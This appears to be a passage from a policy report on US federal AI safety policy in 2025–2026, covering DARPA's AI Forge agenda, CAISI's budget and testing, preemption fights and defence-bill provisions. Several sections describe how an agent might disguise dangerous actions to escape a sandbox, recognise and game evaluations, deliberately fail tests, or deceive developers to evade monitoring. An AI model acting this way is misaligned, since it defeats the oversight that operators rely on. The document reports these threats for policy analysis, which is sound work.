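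Another interpretability problem is tracing why an agent failed, since a small event near the start of a task can cause a failure hundreds of steps later. DARPA wants investigators to be able to do this without access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial systems usually don't have. It also wants software that explains models' behaviour automatically, because experts cannot study every model by hand. Such software could produce fluent but wrong explanations, leading operators to trust a system more than they should.

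The agenda uses "AI control" more broadly than researchers usually do. DARPA applies the term to any technique that makes a system reliably carry out human intent, including better training. One of the problems is to build models that detect when a situation is beyond their abilities and stop to ask for guidance. DARPA says training can fail because developers reward the wrong thing, or because a model learns a goal that fits what they wanted during training but leads to unwanted behavior in a new situation.

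The work on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, is closer to the usual meaning. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy, either because its goals have diverged from its operator's or because it behaves unpredictably on long tasks. Checking every action in advance would be too slow. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and 50 of them could do serious damage, the sandbox might hold those 50 for approval and let the rest go ahead, with monitors reviewing a sample afterwards. This would depend heavily on sorting the actions correctly, since an agent trying to escape might disguise a dangerous action as a routine one.

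Researchers would also look for ways to correct an agent while it is running, for example by removing one of its tools or changing the model's internal signals. DARPA accepts that capable agents can learn to recognize and game evaluations, so it asks for tests that change conditions without warning and check for deception and "goal drift". The tests should also estimate the chance of a rare disaster, which an average score can hide.

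All this goes well beyond the Action Plan. DARPA writes openly about misalignment, deception and "rogue behavior", none of which appear in the plan's research section. Officials can evidently study loss of control under the plan, even though it never mentions the subject, as long as they present the work as a way to make AI reliable for national security.

That purpose still affects the research. DARPA wants sandboxes that hold an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness" and corrections that do not disrupt fast operations. Someone mainly concerned about loss of control might accept a slower or weaker system in return for a firmer limit. This trade-off is clearest in the work on continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from new data while in use. DARPA holds that the military benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to protect the process from enemies who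 feed the model bad data. But even without an enemy, continual learning gradually makes a model different from the version that evaluators tested.

Most of the remaining robustness problems involve a human or AI attacker, who can, for instance, plant a few corrupted files in a model's training data or probe a system thousands of times a second for weaknesses. DARPA included the groups of interacting agents that O'Brien wanted agencies to study, but mainly as a security problem in which an enemy takes over one agent and uses it to mislead the others.

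DARPA justifies funding this research by arguing that companies neglect it because it has no immediate commercial payoff. That is true of some of the work, such as keeping an agent from leaking data between classification levels. It is less true of interpretability, which some developers already use in their evaluations, or of protection against hijacking, which any company that sells agents has good reason to want.

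GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows a shorter list for the second cycle, with nine problems and a new fourth area, assurance, which concerns whether people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. That may help with models that keep learning. The control area now includes "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". If this covers AI systems that do AI research, it brings the programme closer to the severe loss-of-control scenarios, because such a system could help build a successor that its operators do not understand.

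### The missing strategic plan

AI Forge projects last a year, and DARPA is only one of many agencies that fund AI research. A new National AI R&D Strategic Plan could have spread the same priorities to all of them. In April 2025, before the Action Plan existed, NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, invited ideas for an update (*Comments Received in Response to*, 2025). The Action Plan then called for the update to emphasize interpretability, control and robustness alongside research into new ways of making AI more capable, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, noted in its science policy news.

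The update does not appear to have come out. The White House's page for the science office lists no strategic plan for AI research among its releases from 22 May to 29 October 2026.

Agencies also received guidance on research through the memo on research budgets that the White House sends them each year. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) set priorities for one year, and *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) set them for the next. Russell Vought is the president's budget director, and Michael Kratsios directs the White House science office. Each memo guides a single year's budget requests, so the memos are a poor substitute for a long-term plan.

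The nearest replacement is the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026), which makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, alongside undersea and space technology. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, the strategy's appendix lists 12 fields within AI, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". The Action Plan's three subjects therefore remain on an official list, but this is weak evidence of their priority, since the strategy's critical technologies also include brain-computer interfaces and digital assets. The White House promised more detailed strategies for individual technologies, so one for AI may follow, but it would be separate from the research plan.

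### New work and old programmes

NSF first responded to the Action Plan by promising to extend two programmes that were already running before July 2025. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced new AI Research Institutes for basic research and for uses of AI in fields such as health and education. AIP reported that NSF would also start the next phase of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power.

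NSF has since spent more on AI, though mostly for other purposes. It put $380 million into a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can operate through the cloud. It also funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems, which fit the Action Plan's recommendation on testbeds quite well. These testbeds help people find out whether AI is useful in a particular industry. The Wilson Center does not indicate that anyone uses them to test models for deception or resistance to oversight.

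NSF is a full partner in AI Forge, but even there its officials emphasized AI's progress as much as its limits. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, predicted in the agency's announcement that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

DARPA had worked on trustworthy AI for years before the Action Plan. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency had invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 under its AI Next campaign, and its later AI Forward initiative concentrated on trustworthiness. A separate DARPA programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning to make systems that people can explain and verify more easily, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. CLARA has no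 evident connection to the Action Plan, so it is hard to count it as carrying out the plan.

Of the three recommendations in the research section, only this one clearly led to a new programme, AI Forge. DARPA created the programme and, as Trump's advisers had asked, brought in CAISI. The agency also plans to give university teams access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power.

### Kratsios before Congress

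The House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing on the Action Plan on 14 January 2026, with Kratsios as the witness because the science office had coordinated the plan. According to the Wilson Center, he testified that the White House was coordinating the work across government, and he summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

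Interpretability, control and evaluation are not among the three. DARPA still held its AI Forge workshop the same month, and agencies often continue work that their leaders seldom mention, but the ranking matters more when money is short. Kratsios told lawmakers on 22 July 2026 that overall federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration announced more than $5 billion that day for the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science. If AI Forge's council paid the full $1.5 million for one project on each of its original 15 problems, the awards would cost $22.5 million excluding computing, less than 0.5% of the Genesis Mission money.

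## The federal testing centre and its budget, 2025–2026

Most of the testing that the Action Plan recommended fell to CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year. The Biden administration announced CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, which maintains the country's measurement standards. CAISI cannot require companies to hand over their models, so it relies on agreements with them.

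The institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. It and its British counterpart later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first joint evaluation by the two governments. The page lists the institute's budget in March 2024 as $10 million, so its funding has barely changed since.

### A new name and a different mandate

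On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

Much of the centre's work stayed the same. NIST kept the centre in-house and described it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would still write guidance and evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems, with more attention to their commercial potential. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement MacKenzie published for Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

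According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted the centre's evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. Opposing foreign regulation is an odd fit for a measurement laboratory, because foreign regulators might want to rely on its results.

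Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation and called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick wanted AI systems to meet national security standards but did not want those standards to limit developers.

Lutnick's examples do not include loss of control or deception, but "such as" leaves the list open, whereas Romney's bill had barred tests for anything outside its five risks. CAISI's staff could probably have justified work on scheming as a demonstrable risk, because researchers have shown models deliberately failing tests in the laboratory. It would have been harder to justify work on severe loss of control, which nobody had observed. In either case, the staff would have had to persuade a department that had just removed "safety" from their institution's name.

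The administration's 2027 budget request also left open whether CAISI would work on loss of control and scheming. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from June 2026, listed what CAISI would do with more money: test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess the state of AI progress. An evaluator could treat a tendency to deceive as a vulnerability, but nothing in the list requires it. DARPA asked universities for research on deception and "goal drift" the same month, so such language was evidently acceptable elsewhere in the government.

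The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's official term for AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Despite the new name, its work is not limited to systems more capable than people.

### What it has tested

The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan named three CAISI evaluations, all of Chinese models. Such evaluations suit a mandate concerned with foreign adversaries. They are also easier to arrange, because many leading Chinese models have public weights that the centre can download without permission, whereas it needs the developer's cooperation to test an American model before release.

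The centre's work on chemistry came from an agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing infrastructure for AI. The two announced the partnership in February 2025, before the centre was first renamed, and released their first product, a benchmark called DualChem, 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a standardized test of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin.

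Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions that a chemist might ask for good or bad reasons, for instance about a process that could make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. It is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice and where its safeguards fall short. The researchers tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half of the 600 questions right, and the best got about 67%.

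Scale expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship. Models answered most of the questions even when they recognised them as dual-use.

All this concerns misuse. A model that notices a risky question and answers it anyway may have poor judgement, but it has not deceived anyone. DualChem could miss a scheming model, because a model that deliberately gave wrong answers about chemistry would look less useful to a poisoner and therefore safer. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which protects the test against memorised answers but not deliberately wrong ones.

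The centre also leads a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST set it up with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. Together they have extensive expertise in weapons, hacking and disease, but none of the founding members is an obvious source of expertise on AI systems that evade their operators.

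It is hard to say whether CAISI has tested any model for scheming or deception, because it has stopped publishing its results. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why reports on how safely AI systems performed had stopped appearing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Scale announced DualChem itself in October.

### The money, year by year

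Congress funds CAISI through NIST, but NIST's total budget is a poor measure of spending on AI. NIST received $1.157 billion for fiscal 2025 (the year to 30 September 2025), down from $1.46 billion the year before. According to figures that Gates and Szakal presented in March 2026, the whole drop came from a fall in earmarks, the local projects that members of Congress add to spending bills. NIST's research budget stayed at $857 million.

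| NIST budget | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $832 million | $854 million |
| House committee bill | $1.28 billion | $1.30 billion |
| Senate committee bill | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Enacted | $1.847 billion | Undecided in early December 2026 |
| For CAISI | Up to $10 million | $27–28 million requested |

The administration requested $831.9 million for NIST for fiscal 2026, about $325 million less than the agency received in 2025. Appropriators in both chambers wanted more. The Senate committee approved its bill by 19 votes to 10 (Friedman, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*, July 2025). House appropriators approved theirs in September by a closer vote of 34 to 28 (Friedman, *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*, 2025).

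The final figure was higher than either committee's, and a Senate Appropriations Committee summary presented the law as a rejection of Trump's "steep proposed cuts to scientific research". But NIST's research budget fell by $13 million. Earmarks for local projects accounted for $663 million of the agency's $690 million increase, and most of the rest was for repairs and maintenance. The earmarks were about 66 times the amount Congress set aside for CAISI.

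In an explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress provided NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI's work. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still comply with the statement.

The money also came late. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025 with a 43-day government shutdown, and negotiators did not publish the final agreement until January. NIST's spending plan then had to go through executive branch review.

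The following year's request would have more than doubled CAISI's funding while cutting NIST's research budget by $115 million, including large cuts to quantum science and biotechnology. This is some evidence that the White House was not trying to underfund the centre. NIST described the change as an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for its July hearing with Kratsios, gave the new figure as $27 million. The figures seem to differ because NIST counted $947,000 in adjustments to its existing AI budget.

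About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would pay for research, publishing evaluations of frontier models, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The administration submitted this request in April 2026, a few months before Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

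In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a group of U.S. House members asked the leaders of the appropriations committee to fully fund NIST's AI work, including interpretability, testing and evaluation. The House bill that followed gave NIST's research programmes slightly less than Trump had requested. According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, the amount was $119 million below the 2026 level.

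The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The summary from the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists AI among the fields NIST's $1.1 billion would support, but gives no figure for CAISI.

NIST is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI cannot count on the increase yet. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warned that, without stronger protective language, the administration could delay or redirect science money after Congress approves it. CAISI's 2026 funding provision leaves plenty of room for this because it sets a maximum but no minimum.

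ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. That implies a British budget of around $80 million. Even if Congress granted the full 2027 request, CAISI would have only about a third as much.

### Three directors in a few months

The centre had staffing problems as well as money problems in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director, and other staff have left.

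The 2027 budget request would fund 34 new positions in NIST's AI work, but recruits might hesitate to join a body whose leaders change so quickly. AI evaluators can also work for developers or private testing companies, probably for better pay.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to protect the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, but more money would not make up for lost independence if companies and foreign governments stopped trusting the centre's results. Publishing the evaluations would help outsiders judge whether anyone had interfered.

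### Putting the centre into law

Lutnick could rename the institute and redirect its work without Congress because no statute defined it. The 2024 Senate bill would have done so, but it lapsed after clearing committee. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved another bill to define the institute in statute, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

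The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice what Congress set aside for 2026 but less than the administration had requested for 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, which would have put the centre's funding ahead of the British institute's. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

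Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The limit may matter as much as the budget, since CAISI could have money for evaluators and still be unable to hire them as critical technical experts.

The text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered includes a provision for a study of whether the centre should move to another Commerce Department agency or become an agency itself. The study would also recommend any new powers and funding. If the Commerce Secretary carried it out, the results would have to reach the relevant House and Senate committees within 30 days. The provision appears to make the study optional, so Congress might never receive these recommendations.

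Two broader proposals would also cover CAISI. Representative Ted Lieu's AI bill deals with the centre in its first substantive section. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft on frontier AI, deals with it near the start. The draft would also override many state AI laws, so members who want a stronger testing centre might have to accept preemption to get it. H.R. 9363 would let them vote on the centre alone.

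### Who should do the testing?

Obernolte complained that the centre had too many jobs for its budget. The administration requested $16 million to expand CAISI, which was to support 34 new positions in NIST's AI work, or about $470,000 each, presumably including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would support about 21 people, who would have to test American and Chinese models, write guidance for other agencies, work with industry and follow several scientific fields. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

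Industry could instead do most of the testing. Developers already have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, and Trump asked them in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing". Independent companies could also build tests for the government. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could repeat the DualChem exercise in any field officials cared about, while the government analysed the results and made the policy decisions.

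This could save money and spare CAISI from competing for so many staff, though Scale has an interest in selling more tests. The government would still need people who could tell a good test from a bad one, and it would need to run some tests itself, because a developer might otherwise choose methods that made its own model look safe.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards, but AI developers face nothing similar. The comparison understates the difficulty of testing for loss of control, because an AI model, unlike a car, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Checking for this takes time, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not want to wait.

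Another option is to give the testing to the security agencies, much as S. 2938 would give it to the Energy Department. These agencies have classified information about real threats, and testers need some of it to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous. The agencies already help with testing through TRAINS. They are less obviously suited to finding a model that deceives its developer, and they would probably publish little. Openness used to be a good argument for keeping the testing in a civilian agency, but that argument is much weaker now that CAISI has stopped publishing.

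## State-law preemption and the annual defence bills

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would set federal safety rules in return for ending state ones, the usual bargain proposed in 2025 and 2026. By early December 2026, Congress had not agreed on the terms of that bargain. The AI provisions that became law were more limited, and most were in the annual defence bill.

### What each side stood to lose

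Federal preemption can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. If Congress required developers to report a serious AI incident within 30 days, a state could keep a stricter 15-day deadline under a floor, but that deadline would have no effect under a ceiling. Most large AI companies wanted a ceiling.

Supporters of preemption argued that a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state ends up setting the rule for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. They also argued that small firms spend proportionately more on lawyers. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

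Safety groups and many state officials replied that Congress had no federal law to replace the state ones. Their objection became stronger in September 2025, when California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. S. 2938 would not require such reports, so preempting state laws could have removed the country's main legal duty to report scheming.

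A federal safety bill without preemption offered the industry little, since it would add new duties to the existing ones. Preemption with a weak federal standard could leave developers with fewer duties than California alone imposed. Neither side had the 60 Senate votes needed to pass its preferred version.

### The moratorium of 2025

Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws through a bill that could avoid the filibuster. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote, with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The clause included no federal safety standard.

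The bill was moving under reconciliation, and a plain ban on state laws would not have qualified as a tax or spending measure, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to suspend their AI rules.

Opposition came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times that a ten-year freeze was too blunt. Marsha Blackburn and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, but she abandoned it within about a day because the exemptions looked too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

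The vote count exaggerates how unpopular preemption was, since Cruz also voted to remove the clause once it was clear that it would lose. The vote is better evidence that senators would not suspend state laws without federal rules in return. It does not show how they would vote on preemption that came with real federal duties.

### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the fiscal 2026 defence bill, and Trump publicly supported the idea. It again met strong resistance from both parties. The compromise text that negotiators released on 7 December left preemption out, MeriTalk reported. The next day, Trump complained about "50 States, many of them bad actors" (The Hill, 2025) having a part in AI rules and promised an executive order.

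Trump signed the order on 11 December. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump used it to discourage states from keeping their AI laws. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether their existing powers already overrode some state rules.

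The lawsuits would not be easy to win. Without a federal AI statute, the government would have to rely heavily on constitutional arguments, such as the claim that a state unduly burdens interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. The order pointed to a second argument by asking Commerce to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. California's incident-reporting requirement could be one of them, although governments require companies in many other industries to report accidents.

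Even an unsuccessful threat could affect the negotiations, because safety groups' main alternative to a federal deal was keeping the state laws. If states became afraid to pass or enforce them, a weak federal standard would look better. The threat did not deter New York, at least at first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order.

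### The White House's terms

The December order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The proposal was to exempt state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but not state laws on frontier safety.

The White House published its legislative recommendations in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The recommendations also covered children, creators' rights, free speech and jobs. On frontier models, the White House mainly wanted the national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what the models could do.

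The framework offered more than the 2025 moratorium because it proposed federal protections on several subjects. It was still a poor trade for someone worried about loss of control, because it might end California's reporting duties and proposed no federal equivalent. Preemption came up again in the Senate talks of September 2026 and in the FRONTIER Act at the end of the year.

### Why the defence bill passes

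Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has taken place in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, and the Senate Armed Services Committee counts the fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th.

Adding AI safety rules to the annual defence bill has two drawbacks. Most of what the Armed Services committees write applies to the Pentagon, so rules for AI companies in general have to come from other committees, whose chairs can object. Party leaders also tend to drop anything that might delay the bill. In December 2025 they removed both state-law preemption and limits on chip exports. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling to China,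 had passed the Senate as part of the bill in October, but The Hill reported that the White House resisted it. Proposals with powerful opponents rarely survive this stage, though provisions that set up studies or committees often do.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to plan for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, through a new Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

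Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had introduced a separate bill that July to create such a committee, named the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that negotiators removed the phrase from the committee's name but kept it in the committee's duties. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the bill defined AGI but the final act does not, so the committee may have to define the term itself.

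The committee's co-chairs are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's second-highest military officer. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). CAISI has no seat on the committee. The members are senior enough to change policy, but they have little time and few are likely to be AI specialists.

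The committee has six tasks. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing very advanced AI systems and reducing their risks. It must forecast which technologies, from frontier models to new chip designs, might lead to AGI. It must assess where adversaries are heading and how general-purpose AI would affect future commanders. It must also write a strategy for using and overseeing such systems, with estimates of the money and staff needed, and develop options for defending against an enemy that has them.

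The act gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to form the committee, which must meet at least every three months. Its report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If the committee started on the deadline and met only every three months, it might hold only three meetings before reporting. This section of the act expires at the end of 2027.

### Does it cover loss of control?

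Section 1535 does not mention loss of control, scheming or deception. Its closest provision requires the strategy to assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical, policy or other means. The strategy must also set out guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse.

An override is an important safeguard against loss of control, so the committee has to consider at least part of the problem. But the clause is in a passage about effects on commanders, and it requires only an assessment, not a working off switch. An officer could report that every system had a shutdown command without asking whether an AI agent might disable it or hide what it was doing. The threat analysis wouldn't address this either, because it covers only adversaries' use of AI.

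The first task gives the committee more freedom. A policy on the risks of systems "more advanced than any existing" ones could reasonably include systems that resist correction. The committee could study these systems without further authority, but it could also leave them out and still comply.

### Did the Pentagon form the committee?

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the committee's formation or published any of its work. The committee may have met in private, since the act does not require an announcement.

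On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the Pentagon's plans and request a staff briefing within 60 days. His office published the letter as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" at the time.

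Nearly all of Banks's questions concerned China. The senator wanted the committee to estimate how far China lags behind American AI, work out how to detect secret data centres, and study how China might sabotage American models. Banks also asked whether AI systems could become good enough at AI research to speed up their own progress. Many researchers see this as a path to losing control, but Banks's worry in the letter was that one country might gain a lasting lead.

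Congress can enforce this kind of deadline. For example, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, would limit the Air Force Secretary's travel money until the Pentagon gives a briefing on a laboratory project. Section 1535 has no such penalty, and the report due in January will be the first public sign of whether its committee has done its work.

### Testing the Pentagon's own systems

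Other sections of the fiscal 2026 act may matter more in practice because they apply to systems the Pentagon already uses. Section 1533 creates a team under the chief AI officer to write a framework for assessing AI models that includes testing procedures and security requirements. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team disbands by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which says it helped the section survive the final negotiations, welcomed it as a durable basis for oversight.

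The Institute for Law & AI lists it among the act's most important provisions for responsible AI, along with the steering committee and new security rules for procurement. The security rules are unusual because they apply to private companies. The Pentagon must write physical and cyber security standards for AI and include them in the relevant contracts, so developers that want those contracts will have to comply. Better security makes models harder to steal but does little to stop them from misbehaving where they are already running.

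Kraus doubts that the Pentagon will apply the assessment framework as cautiously as its wording suggests. The department's AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and sets up a board to remove barriers to AI adoption. The argument has some force, since moving slowly in wartime can lead to deaths. It is weaker for a system that might act against its operators, because fielding it sooner also brings any harm sooner.

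The office that has overseen the Pentagon's responsible use of AI since 2022 is also understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten positions, according to a government audit reported in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

Work on the next defence bill began in late May 2026, when the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released their drafts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee sent its version to the floor on 15 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still the committee text. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

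Members of both chambers proposed amendments on AI. In June, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would have revised a section of the fiscal 2019 defence act on the Pentagon's AI research so that the chief AI officer led the coordination of that work.

In the Senate, Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, offered an amendment on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". The text on GovInfo begins by defining the antitrust laws, which suggests that the sponsors wanted to let rival developers share warnings without breaking competition law. Such sharing could help with loss of control if a company that found its model evading a safeguard told the others how the model did it. The Senate left the amendment on the table, so senators could still have called it up for a vote.

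Some of the AI provisions again concern chips. The Senate committee's bill would require an annual assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military power. This measure is much milder than the export limits that negotiators dropped in 2025, so it is more likely to survive negotiations.

In October the Center for American Progress urged Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations in the final act. House leaders had a text ready on 8 December, apparently the compromise between the chambers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act, so its negotiators were willing to include unrelated legislation.

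Harrigan wanted the amendment in the title on research and testing. No section in that title has the amendment's heading, though negotiators could have moved the text elsewhere. The only heading there that mentions AI is for a pilot programme on "automated data security posture management", software that tracks where an organization keeps sensitive data and who can access it. The programme may help protect the data that military AI systems use, but it would not test how those systems behave.

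## The June 2026 executive order on voluntary review of frontier models

While Congress worked on the defence bills, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but does not require them to. Within four weeks, the administration had pushed one company into withdrawing two models and another into holding one back, and critics began to doubt that the scheme was voluntary.

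### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company initially refused to release it to the public. It could expose flaws in the systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to the ChinaTechNews.com report *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic eventually released the model with restrictions on its use.

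By early May, officials were discussing several responses. One was for the Pentagon to safety-test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The next day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a broader proposal, which The New York Times had reported, to vet all new models before they reached the market. Some officials preferred a weaker version, in which the government would see new models first but could not block them. The order Trump signed four weeks later is closest to that version.

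The White House had planned a ceremony on 21 May for Trump to sign an earlier draft of the order, but he called it off a few hours beforehand, as Chen reported in *Trump Pulled the Federal AI Review Order at the Last Minute*. A LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, quotes a commentator who wrote that Trump had found the draft too regulatory.

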